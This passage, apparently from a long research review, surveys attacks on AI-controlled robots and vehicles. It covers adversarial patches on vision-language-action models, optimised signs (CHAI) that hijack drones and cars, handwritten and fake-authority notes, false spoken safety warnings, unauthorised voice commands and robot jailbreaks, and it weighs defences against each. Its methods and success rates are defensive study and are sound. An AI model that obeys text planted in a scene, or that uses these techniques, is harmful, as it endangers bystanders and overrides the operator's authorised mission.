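where τ is the distance and angles from which the camera sees the object, E is the average over many such views, and L is lower when the policy steers the gripper towards the object. Training over many views stops the pattern from depending on any one of them.

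A flat patch lured the gripper in 73% of simulated runs and the textured object did so in 78% when the camera was within 10 degrees of facing them directly. At 70 to 90 degrees, the rates were 10.6% and 34.2%. Lee and colleagues then tested printed cubes and cylinders on a real Fetch robot with a wrist camera, in two settings with different targets. The table gives the share of trials in which the gripper came within 10 cm of the adversarial object and was closer to it than to anything else.

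| Condition | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard trials | 60–73% | 50–53% |
| Steady dim or bright light | 50–57% | 47–53% |
| Changing light from a screen | 37% | 33% |
| Object moved during the task | 47% | 40% |
| 40–70% of the object hidden | 43% | 37% |

Changing light reduced the attack's success more than dim or bright light did, but the attack still worked in about a third of trials. The standard trials had 30 attempts per object, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The policy was a small network trained to reach for one object, and approaching the wrong object does not in itself injure anyone.

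Greater distance can make an attack more or less effective. In the simulated trials, the textured object lured the gripper in 61.6% of runs that began 25 to 36 cm away and in 97.4% of those that began 69 to 80 cm away, probably because the longer approach gave errors more time to grow. When a patch is too far away, though, the camera captures little of its detail. *AdvScene* (2026) reports that patches viewed nearly head-on in physical scenes worked about 61% to 63% of the time within three metres, but only 25% of the time beyond that. The effect of viewing angle also depended on distance. At angles beyond 45 degrees, patches worked 0.2% of the time at less than a metre but 67% of the time between one and three metres. A patch's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the viewing conditions.

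Extra cameras do not necessarily protect a robot, because an adversarial object may be visible to several of them. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an object visible to one camera lowered task success by 14% to 19%, and one visible to three cameras lowered it by 31% to 40%.

Attackers need less knowledge than they did in ANNIE, at least for robots built on public models. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) made patches using one set of simulated tasks and tried them on others. Seven kinds of patch cut OpenVLA's success rate on the other tasks from its normal 53–73% to 10% or less. On one set of tasks, one patch cut the success rate of π0, another public VLA, from 95% to 25%, but two others had no visible effect. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also reports that a patch made against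 one model transferred to other robot policies.

People can see a patch and may think it is a strange sticker, but they have no reason to connect it with a robot's behaviour. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a method for making patches that look natural, so asking staff to watch for odd patterns would be a weak defence.

### Spoofing the sensor itself

Sensor spoofing sends a false physical signal to a device's sensors. Gong and colleagues describe sound that disturbs a camera's stabilising hardware, and lasers that make a car's LiDAR (a light-based distance scanner) miss real objects at high speed. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) also covers false satellite positions, phantom obstacles in LiDAR data, and sound that makes a motion sensor register rotation that never happened.

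These attacks need no access to the robot's software, but they need equipment and a suitable position. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that cheap, portable lasers can affect optical sensors from more than ten metres away. But keeping the beam on a sensor at that distance often requires a fixed setup, and holding it on a moving robot is much harder than leaving a printed object on the robot's table. Sound attacks on motion sensors require knowing the sensor's resonant frequency.

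### When a wrong prediction does no harm

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop with moderate braking of 4 m/s². If a patch hides a stop sign from the car's vision model until the car is 40 metres away, the model is fooled in frame after frame, but the car can still stop in time. A much smaller error could be more serious. An attack that turns the car two degrees off course for two seconds moves it almost a metre to one side, possibly into another lane.

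Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish a model's wrong prediction from a failure of the vehicle. They began with 9,748 search results and, after filtering and following references, kept 21 studies in which an attack on a learned model led to a vehicle failure such as a crash, a sudden stop or a lane departure. Some of the excluded studies tested attacks on autonomous vehicles but reported only the model's errors.

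One of the 21, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), found that existing attacks for hiding objects did not cause system-level failures. Those attacks ignored the vehicle's physical properties, including its braking, steering rate and sensor positions. Designing the attack around these properties raised its success rate by about 70%. A crude attack's failure is therefore only limited reassurance, because an attacker who studies the vehicle can do better.

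Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish two ways a model's error can lead to a failure. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an error that should cause a particular outcome, such as reversing the predicted steering direction so that the car leaves its lane. In an untargeted attack, the attacker causes any error and sees what the vehicle does. Their taxonomy cannot show how often wrong predictions lead to failures, because it includes only studies that reported a failure. Most of the studies also took place in simulators.

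ANNIE's results show the same gap in robot arms. When ACT had to place a cup on a plate, the attack eliminated its normal task success but caused a safety violation in only 20% of runs. Under attack, Baku lost only a fifth of its normal task success when putting an apple on a plate but broke a safety rule in 70% of runs, so measuring task success alone would have missed most of the danger.

In the patch studies, a fall in task success from 72% to 12% shows that a patch can reliably disrupt a robot, but not how often the robot would hit someone.

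### Cross-checking the sensors

A patch can change what a camera image appears to show, but it cannot change the angles of the robot's joints. Wang and colleagues use this difference to detect attacks. Their method takes the joint readings, the known shape of the arm and the position of the camera, and calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the VLA's internal visual features to find where the model seems to perceive the arm. The mismatch is

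D = √(Σₖ πₖ dₖ²)

where k runs over small regions of the image, πₖ is the share of the evidence for the arm that lies in region k, and dₖ is the distance from that region to the nearest place where the arm should be. A large D raises an alarm. The method then suppresses the regions that contribute most to the mismatch, so that the robot can continue.

On OpenVLA, a randomly chosen attacked frame scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time on average for every attack tested. On a real robot arm, a patch cut success from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20. With the defence on, the system detected the attack in all 20 trials and completed the task in 16. In simulation, the defence changed the success rate on clean tasks by no more than three percentage points.

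Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the check worked. Patches that avoided detection lost most of their effect on the robot. This is encouraging, but the test covered variants of one attack on one set of simulated tasks.

The check can't detect a patch that makes a cup look like rubbish but leaves the image of the arm alone, because the joint readings still match the camera image. The method also needs a calibrated camera and trustworthy joint readings, and an attacker inside the robot's network might be able to falsify those readings. Nobody has tested the method against ANNIE.

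Comparing camera and LiDAR data catches some of these cases, but one object can fool both sensors. The driving taxonomy includes a 3D-printed traffic cone that neither sensor detected. Nearly all the attacks it lists on multi-sensor systems needed white-box knowledge of the model, so combining sensors may still make an attack harder.

A robot also has to act on the disagreement. In *RIPA* (2026), a language model controlling a robot received false LiDAR data showing obstacles in seven of eight directions. It treated the robot as trapped even though the way ahead was clear.

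### Training against attacks

Developers can also train the model on attacked images. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that retraining the part of OpenVLA that processes images cut failure rates under the study's own patch attack by an average of 34.2% in simulation. Unlike the cross-check, this training adds no monitoring step while the robot works, but developers have to guess which attacks to train on.

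Wu and colleagues found that training with altered colours and brightness did not help the robot recover from a patch. Training on adversarial images raised recovery on the long tasks from 7.7% to between 41% and 49% when the retrained model took control 0.4 seconds after the attack began to have an effect. When it took control after two seconds, recovery was about 21%. A correct alarm after two seconds may therefore come too late to save the task, though it could still be used to stop the robot.

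Success on clean tasks barely changed in that study, but this measure can miss other problems. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) shows that an ordinary spotlight can disrupt VLAs. Training with simple image variations seemed to solve this in simulation, but real-world tests revealed that the model had learned to ignore colour. A robot trained this way might work well under a spotlight but pick up the wrong cup when asked for the blue one.

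Certified defences guarantee protection against patches within stated limits. Wang and colleagues describe CertVLA, which hides different parts of the image and checks whether the chosen actions agree. Running the VLA several times adds substantial computation on a robot that may have less than half a second to react.

If these defences fail, a printed patch may still be on the table after the attack, but an altered video frame is lost unless the robot saved it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* analyses a robot design in which no component keeps signed records of its sensor data.

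## Command injection through written signs

Unlike an adversarial patch, a written sign can redirect a robot that reads everything correctly. The main evidence comes from *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), a study by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) led from the University of California, Santa Cruz. The researchers placed text in view of drones and cars controlled by vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text.

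### How CHAI designs a sign

An attacker who puts a sign on a roof does not know from which angle or height a drone will see it. Burbano and colleagues therefore looked for one sign that works across many photographs:

maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ]

Iᵢ is one of the photographs, and π is the sign's wording and colours. The function g pastes the sign into the photograph. The model f receives the edited photograph and the text prompt p, and yᵢ is the decision the attacker wants. The sum counts the photographs for which the model makes that decision.

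The search has two stages. In the first, another language model receives the robot's task and proposes short phrases. A program pastes each phrase into the photographs, queries the target model for an action and feeds the result back, so that the next proposal can improve on the last. This stage produces up to ten phrases. The second stage tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the most successful ones and samples more like them. Both stages need only the target model's outputs, not its weights.

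Wording mattered more than appearance. In the drone landing task, poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time, phrases from the list in plain colours 25.5%, and the full method 72.8%. The 25.5% covers every phrase on the list, so part of the rise to 72.8% may come from picking the best phrase. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the researchers do not fully understand why appearance makes a difference.

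### What the signs did to drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one with a sign labeling it safe. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM chose an action based on six camera views of a real street, where a sign carried a conflicting instruction. In the third, a drone tracking program called CloudTrack searched for a police car, and the attacker put police lettering on a civilian car.

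The target models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with eight billion parameters. The table shows how often they gave the attacker's chosen answer on photographs that were not used to design the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
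| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The results for GPT-4o are strong. InternVL's driving result is much weaker, because the model already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without a sign, and both figures have a spread of about 15 percentage points. The study used only just over a hundred images. Its introduction gives a top success rate of 95.5% for the tracking task, but no figure in its results tables exceeds 92.5%.

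The baseline was SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs text for one image at a time. With GPT-4o, on the photographs used to design the signs, CHAI succeeded 72.8% of the time at drone landing, compared with 6.3% for SceneTAP, and 92% of the time at tracking, compared with 77%. CHAI signs designed for a single view succeeded at landing 84.4% of the time on that view, but only 48.4% of the time on new scenes.

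Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English each made DriveLM turn left. These were single examples, so there are no success rates by language. In simulated rain, the attack still succeeded between 62.5% and about 80% of the time in the landing and tracking tasks.

The group tested a complete flight in AirSim, a drone simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign on a roof strewn with debris, it landed there in 92% of runs.

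The physical test used a small robot car in a corridor with a second car blocking its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed 4.3% of the time. This rose to 87.8% with a printed sign on the blocking car and 92.5% with the sign off to one side. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the car and 42.1% with it to the side. These rates come from the models' answers to photographs taken by the car's camera in different positions and lighting. UC Santa Cruz says the signs overrode the car's navigation, but the study does not report how many collisions occurred. The test is good evidence that a paper sign seen through a real camera changes the model's decision, but weaker evidence of how often a crash would follow.

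### Where the failure occurs

GPT-4o's explanations in the corridor test show that it recognized the hazard but gave more weight to the sign. It reported a vehicle ahead, read the paper sign on it correctly, and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then took the sign to mean that going forward was safe.

*AIRGuard* (2026), a study of software agents, gives this kind of mistake the name "authority confusion". An agent makes it when it treats content that an attacker could have influenced as enough reason to act. In simplified notation, the principle it violates is

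Suggested(a | H) ⇏ Justified(a | g, H)

where a is an action, H is everything the agent has observed so far and g is the user's goal. Text in the scene may suggest an action, but the justification has to come from the goal and the rules that apply to the task.

The text in CHAI included orders and false statements, which need different checks. A rule against following orders on strangers' signs would keep a car from obeying a sign telling it to go. The sign on the roof is a false statement. A drone looking for a safe roof could reasonably consider written information, but it should have compared the claim with the people it could see. The police lettering is even harder to check because the search relies on lettering, and such lettering might fool a human searcher too.

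Better vision does not prevent command injection through signs and may make it worse. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher attack success rates on new images to its better text recognition. Comparing the camera image with the robot's joint readings can expose a patch that distorts perception, but it would not detect a malicious sign. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot must determine both what a text means and what it is permitted to change, including which of the robot's skills it may call on and whether it may alter safety rules.

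### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to get text into the camera's view, for example by writing on a roof they own, holding up a poster or leaving a note on a table. They do not have to touch the robot or enter its network.

CHAI also assumes that the attacker can query the target model and knows the task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Burbano and colleagues say that product documents often disclose this information and that it can leak in other ways. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider often cannot observe the user's request, because it may be a private voice command. It therefore studies attacks that do not depend on knowing the request.

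Much cruder signs can work too. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, wrote 20 short notes by hand, without automated search. They photographed each one on a table with a robot arm and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan how to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. The arm never moved. Over 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never produced a result the attacker wanted.

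Notes that were plain labels, such as one naming a default basket, never worked. Notes written to look like messages from the system, the operator or a safety authority worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the real operator had worded the command. On Qwen, they worked no more than 13% of the time.

Notes that tried to replace the sorting rule worked only when the operator's command stated a rule, and then they succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. The more detailed command made this attack possible by giving the attacker a rule to overwrite.

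Samarakoon and colleagues split each model's success rate into two parts:

attack success ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned 35.1% of the notes and obeyed 76.7% of those, so it mentioned and obeyed about 27% of all notes. Gemini mentioned more of them (52.1%) but obeyed a smaller share of those it mentioned (56.4%). Qwen mentioned the fewest (24.2%) and obeyed only 20.7% of those. A model may therefore seem resistant partly because it overlooks the note, which would not help against a more prominent one.

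### A flyer and a robot dog

iThome's June 2026 article *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration of the same idea in Taipei by researchers from the security company VicOne, who had trained a robot dog to react to pictures. The dog took up a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer and drew a heart with its front legs at a picture of a smiling woman. When the researchers laid a flyer with phrases about combat in large bold type over the picture of the woman, the dog switched from the heart to a punching pose.

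The demonstration took place at the conference, which ran from May 5 to 7, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *2026 CYBERSEC Taiwan Grand Opening* (2026).

This was a stage show by VicOne, which describes itself as a Trend Micro subsidiary that sells cybersecurity software and services to carmakers and is extending that work to robots (VicOne, 2026). Its researchers trained the model, chose the two reactions and designed the flyer. iThome doesn't give the number of attempts or mention a trial with a blank flyer, which would have been a useful comparison because the flyer was placed over the picture that normally triggered the heart. The event shows that a real robot's gesture can change when a flyer appears, but it adds little to what CHAI had already measured.

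### Who would notice

Bystanders can read a sign, so this attack is easier to notice than a hidden backdoor. But streets and warehouses are full of signs, and few people would see one on a roof. Burbano and colleagues suggest that a sign in another language would be less obvious to English speakers. They also describe an attacker who shows the message on a removable display and deletes it afterwards.

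The operator may not notice anything odd either, because a drone that lands on one of two roofs and explains that the roof is marked as safe appears to be doing its job. A filter for harmful language would probably pass the sign, since a statement that a roof is safe is not offensive or dangerous in itself.

Logs look more promising. Samarakoon and colleagues found that the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. An investigator could search for plans that cite text in the scene, or the robot could pause whenever it produces such a plan. However, the models had to output their choice first and their reason last, so the reason may be a justification generated after the decision. In one of the CHAI driving examples, the model's stated reason for turning left was to follow the traffic signal and road markings. An investigator searching that log for a suspicious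 sign would find no mention of one, and could only discover the sign if the car had also saved the image.

### Masking, warnings and second checks

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on the same photographs. The first warns the model in the prompt to ignore instructions that appear in the scene. The second sends the finished plan back to the same model in a fresh call, along with the image and the operator's command, and the model corrects the plan if it does not follow the command. The third uses text recognition software to find writing in the image and covers the writing with a plain colour before the image goes to the model. The table gives the attack success rates.

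| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check against the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text masking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the defences reduced success at the sorting task when the note was harmless. The warning is the easiest to add but unreliable. When the operator's command stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time despite the warning.

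The second check failed mostly on notes written to seem authoritative, such as fake safety notices. The checking model receives the same photograph, so the note can influence it too. For a task this simple, the note could not influence a checker given only the command and the plan, but that checker could not catch mistakes about what is on the table.

Masking gave complete protection against these notes, but they were plain printed sheets in a fixed position, so software could find them easily. Text recognition often fails on low-contrast writing, and nobody tried to hide the notes from it. Masking also hides text the robot may need. A robot that fetches medicine has to read the label, and Samarakoon and colleagues give warehouse shelves and food packaging as further examples.

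Labelling sources would keep the text but record where it came from. Liu and colleagues recommend attaching a source, an identity, a level of authority, a time and a permitted influence to each piece of information that reaches the planner, but they did not test this. Only 5 of the 61 defence records in their survey cover text in the scene.

The warning in the prompt is a rough version of source labelling, since it identifies text in the image as not coming from the operator. Its mixed results suggest that a label is not enough if the model can disregard it. Software outside the model would have to enforce the limits, for example by blocking any change to the target basket unless the operator's command allows it.

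### Signs that a robot should obey

A robot that ignored all writing would drive past a "Road Closed" sign. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models on helpful and misleading text. Without a defence, most were more easily swayed by the misleading text. GPT-5 often ignored both kinds, although it could read them, so a newer model may resist malicious signs by ignoring signs in general, including useful ones.

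Chang and colleagues propose splitting the work among three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second uses that list and the user's request to classify the text as a legitimate restriction or an attempt to take over the task. The third makes the plan.

An experiment compared this method with a filter that removes every instruction found in the image. It used seven styles of inserted text and an image-editing program built on GPT-4o, not a robot. With no defence, misleading text succeeded 5–29% of the time, depending on the style, and helpful text 17–65%. The filter reduced both rates to zero. The three-call method held the rate for misleading text to 1–5% and raised the rate for helpful text to 81–100%. A plan counted as following the inserted text if its wording was closer to that text's goal than to the user's, so these figures measure plans, not actions.

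The evidence from robots consists of individual cases. A robot arm with no defence planned to move a toy despite a handwritten warning about wet paint on it. It also refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained words about stopping. With the three-call method, it handled both cases correctly. In a replay of CHAI's landing attack, the method compared the sign with the people visible on the roof and chose the other roof.

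The third call looks risky because it hides the user's request and plans only from the sign whenever the second call classifies the sign as helpful. A sign wrongly classified as helpful would then have more control than it had over an unprotected robot. Fake safety notices seem well suited to this attack, since they were among the most successful notes in the sorting study. One said that the blue basket was out of use, which might be true in a real workshop.

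A safer rule would let signs restrict what a robot does without giving it new goals. A car could stop for a "Road Closed" sign but would not take directions from a billboard. An attacker could still stop the robot by putting up a fake warning. Liu and colleagues describe research in which such false alarms made robots halt repeatedly. Stopping also isn't always an option, for example when a drone has to land.

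How much text a robot should trust also depends on where it works. Burbano and colleagues note that checking who issued an instruction is feasible in a home, where the robot can recognize everyone entitled to give orders, but not on a public street. A self-driving car has to respond to a road worker it has never seen, who may be holding a handmade sign. The problem is easier in a warehouse, where the robot could read shelf labels in known positions and mask everything else.

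Three calls in sequence may also be too slow for driving, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during each extra second of delay.

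## Command injection by people without authority

A person who speaks or types a command to a robot may have no authority to give it. Suppose a hospital operator tells a delivery robot to take medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. On the way, a visitor says Station 101 has closed and asks the robot to go to Station 103 instead. The robot drives there safely and leaves the medicine at the wrong station.

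Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) call this "safety-compliant mission hijacking" in *AuthGuard-R*. Their version of the example puts the message on a printed notice, but they also consider it arriving as speech or typed text. An attacker could similarly get a robot to pick up the wrong container, enter a room outside its route, or record video during a job that needs only navigation.

They define the attack with three conditions, each equal to 0 or 1:

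hijack(P, M) = X(P) × S(P) × (1 − A(P, M))

Here P is the robot's plan and M is the mission the operator authorised. X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, S is 1 if every action passes the safety rules, and A is 1 if every action falls within the mission. The visitor's request gives X = 1, S = 1 and A = 0, so it counts as a hijack.

A safety filter calculates only S, from inputs such as speed, force and distance to people. Station 103 is as safe a destination as Station 101, so stricter limits on speed or force would not detect the attack. The filter would need information about where the operator wanted the medicine to go.

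### A gate for authority and a gate for safety

In AuthGuard-R, the language model can propose actions but cannot authorise them. Before the robot sets off, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that specifies the robot, the package, the permitted places, actions and tools, any numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator checks this mission and signs it digitally. Any later change would invalidate the signature.

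Each action a that the model proposes must then pass two gates:

execute(a) = G_A(a) ∧ G_S(a)

The authority gate, G_A, compares the action with the signed mission and rejects it if any field, such as the robot, object, destination or time, does not match. The safety gate, G_S, separately checks whether the action is physically acceptable. The authority gate is ordinary software with fixed rules, so nothing the visitor says can make it accept an action that does not match the mission.

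The system also uses source labelling, with fixed rules for what each source may change. The planner can learn from speech in the corridor that a station has closed, but that speech can't change the destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator has to sign a new mission for Station 103.

### What the tests of AuthGuard-R measured

Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 unauthorised actions that would pass the safety gate, along with 7 legitimate ones. They then ran all 18 through three versions of the system.

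| Defence | Unauthorised actions approved | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Safety gate only | 11 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Both gates | 0 of 11 | 0 of 7 |

The test was designed to make the safety gate fail completely, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how often real attacks would fall into it. The experiment did not test the authority gate alone, but that gate would have blocked the same 11 actions, because the safety gate had accepted all of them. Seven legitimate actions are too few to say much about false refusals. Even a gate that wrongly refused a third of legitimate actions would have about a 6% chance of accepting all seven.

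They then tested whether real language models would propose unauthorised actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, both well behind the best models of late 2026, each received 60 attacks with fixed wording and 60 with wording adapted to its replies. Claude complied with 11 of the fixed attacks and 12 of the adapted ones, and Qwen with 50 and 36. The authority gate rejected all 109 resulting actions.

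The 120 trials of fixed attacks are closer to a dozen separate tests. They covered six types of attack on two models, with ten repeats of each combination, and in 11 of the 12 combinations either every repeat worked or none did.

The gate's early failure may be more informative than its perfect score. It approved an injected order to return to base because the signed mission did not limit returns to when the robot's battery was low. Once the researchers added that condition, the gate rejected the order. The gate can therefore block only actions that the mission rules out. A hospital delivery can be specified in a few fields, but a request to tidy the living room would need either a long list of permitted objects and places or a mission so broad that an attacker could do a lot within it.

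Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet run the system in a simulator or on a robot, and they report no measured delay. They argue that the robot can verify the signature once per mission and then make mostly quick lookups, and that waiting for a supervisor to approve a risky action may take much longer than the computing. They also did not measure whether the robot would complete its original job after a rejection. If the visitor keeps talking and the model keeps proposing Station 103, the medicine may never reach Station 101.

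### False warnings that stop a robot

An attacker who only wants to stop a robot can give it a false safety warning. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes a cheap speaker hidden behind a warehouse shelf that plays a short warning of a fault in the robot's motor. The speech recogniser transcribes the warning correctly, and the language model halts the robot. The attack works through the meaning of the words rather than by overloading the system, as a conventional denial-of-service attack does.

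The simulated home robot received a picture of a room, a task and a transcript of nearby speech, and chose from 25 functions. The attacker knew nothing about the model and used ordinary safety phrases. Without added defences, the four models stopped for 9.6% to 40.4% of these phrases, depending on the model, and almost never stopped when there was no warning. The stop rates for the six most effective phrases, listed below, were much higher.

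| Warnings at one decision | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

According to the study's introduction, the 98.3% figure came from conversations with several turns, but the results show that it came from single decisions. The highest stop rate in four-turn conversations was 87.0%. The introduction also states that two different warnings are two to four times as effective as repeating one, but for these six phrases they were 1.0 to 2.0 times as effective.

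Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. In terms of probability, the reasoning would be

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are how many times more likely each warning is in an emergency than otherwise. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each warning is 30 times more likely in an emergency, two independent warnings raise the probability to about 47%. But if both come from the same hidden speaker, the second adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 3%. A transcript does not reveal whether the warnings share a source. The explanation fits the models' stated reasoning, but Steinberg and Gal present it as a hypothesis.

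Warnings were less effective when the models could check them against the camera image. Across all models and defences, a reported spill on the floor stopped the robot 2.4% of the time, compared with 10.9% for a reported fault inside a motor. The models could not check the motor claim because they had no motor temperature reading.

### The cost of ignoring warnings

Anyone within earshot can stop a robot that obeys every warning. Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced the average stop rate for the five most effective phrases from 67.6% to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A robot arm with that instruction might keep moving while somebody shouts that a child's hand is in the way.

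Some models stalled instead of stopping. With the same instruction, Qwen stopped in 10% of attack trials, but 98% of the trials were disrupted, mostly because Qwen paused to acknowledge the warning. The attack accounts for only about 31.5 percentage points of that 98%, since Qwen often stalled without an attack too.

Telling the models to accept audio only from registered voices left the average stop rate at 57.8%. The models received only transcripts, so they could not recognise voices. Having an earlier component label speakers as verified or unknown did not reliably help either. InternVL's stop rate fell from 11.8% to 4.9%, averaged over all phrases and defences, but Gemini's and Qwen's rose by about two points.

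Removing Qwen's safety training did not make it stop less often in response to the warnings. The version without this training stopped for 14.5% of them, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version, so the tendency to stop seems to come from following instructions in general.

Accepting only authorised people's instructions works poorly for emergency commands, because a stranger should be able to stop a robot in a real emergency. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping. Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the language model, such as voice verification and hardware that blocks dangerous movements, but did not test any.

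A reasonable compromise would be to let anyone pause the robot but not keep it stopped. The robot could halt, check its motor temperature and proximity sensors, and then either continue or call the operator. An attacker could still pause it repeatedly. One 20-second pause every minute would take up a third of the robot's working time, but the pattern would be easy to see in its records.

### From agreement to movement

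Researchers have also used speech and text to make robots do openly harmful things. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes a 2024 attack that succeeded every time against a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a wheeled robot and a self-driving simulator.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 made a Go2 robot behave aggressively using only input to its microphone and camera (Antipov, 2026, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*). According to the headline, the robot attacked a person, but the text describes changes in its behaviour and gives no success rate. BT6 also warned that something a robot heard earlier can make it ignore, delay or reinterpret its operator's later commands. If so, the operator might not be able to correct the robot by voice alone.

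To make a robot carry out a harmful request, an attacker must get the language model both to agree and to produce valid commands that the robot can physically execute, as Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*. Many jailbreaks written for chatbots fail against robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot doesn't have.

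For a request that requires movement, the chance of a physical effect is roughly

P(effect) = P(proposed) × P(valid | proposed) × P(allowed | valid) × P(completed | allowed)

The terms are the probabilities that the model proposes the action, that the robot's software can run it, that any gates approve it, and that the robot completes it. An attack with a high planning rate can have a low execution rate if any of the last three probabilities is low. In the AuthGuard-R trials, Qwen proposed 83% of the actions in the fixed attacks, but the authority gate approved none of them.

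A verbal refusal is not reliable either. Huang, V B and colleagues describe cases where a model refused a request in words but still produced the commands to carry it out. A test that checks only the verbal reply could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger. The danger also depends on the surroundings, since an order to move forward is harmless in an empty room but not at the top of a staircase.

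This gap is probably narrower for false warnings. A robot can stop without following a route or gripping anything, so a model's decision to halt is more likely to be carried out than a decision to fetch a knife. However, Steinberg and Gal measured only decisions in a simulation, and a real robot might take time to stop or have to finish a movement first.

### Who can speak to the robot, and what a log can show

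The attacker needs a way to speak or type to the robot. Any visitor could speak to a robot in a hospital corridor or a shop. In a home, the voice could come from a guest, a child or a loudspeaker in another room. Typed commands usually require access to an app or a chat window, so a login can keep strangers out. Steinberg and Gal's most far-reaching attacker uses a network or supply-chain attack to deliver the command injection. This attacker controls a cloud speech-recognition service and can insert warnings into the transcripts of many robots at once.

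Bystanders may not find the spoken commands suspicious, because people often redirect deliveries and shout warnings. A filter for harmful language would let both through, as it would a false sign. Staff might also blame a misplaced package on a mix-up and a stalled robot on slow software. After repeated false alarms, operators learn to ignore the robot's calls for help.

Records are the best chance of finding out what happened, provided they identify the speaker. A log containing only the transcript would show that someone mentioned Station 103 but not who. AuthGuard-R records the source of each piece of information and the reason for each decision, and links the records as

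Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

where H produces a short digital fingerprint and ‖ means joining the data. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old record changes every later fingerprint. An attacker could still replace the whole log unless the system keeps a recent fingerprint elsewhere. Storing voice recordings would make it easier to identify the speaker, but a hospital or household might reasonably object to a robot that keeps them.

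An injected command can usually make a robot do only what it is already able and permitted to do. A delivery robot can take medicine to the wrong place or fail to deliver it, and an arm with a knife can seriously injure someone. This limit depends on the language model staying separate from the rest of the robot's software. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a December 2025 talk at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, describes how a single spoken or typed sentence led to full control of a humanoid robot's computer. An attacker with that control is no longer restricted to the skills the language model could call.

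## API abuse on a single robot: the Reachy Mini study

A malicious sign or spoken command works only if the language model follows it. An attack that rewrites the model's standing instructions depends less on the model's compliance. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on one robot at the University of Derby. All 11 prompt injections failed, while both routes they tested through an unprotected settings interface succeeded.

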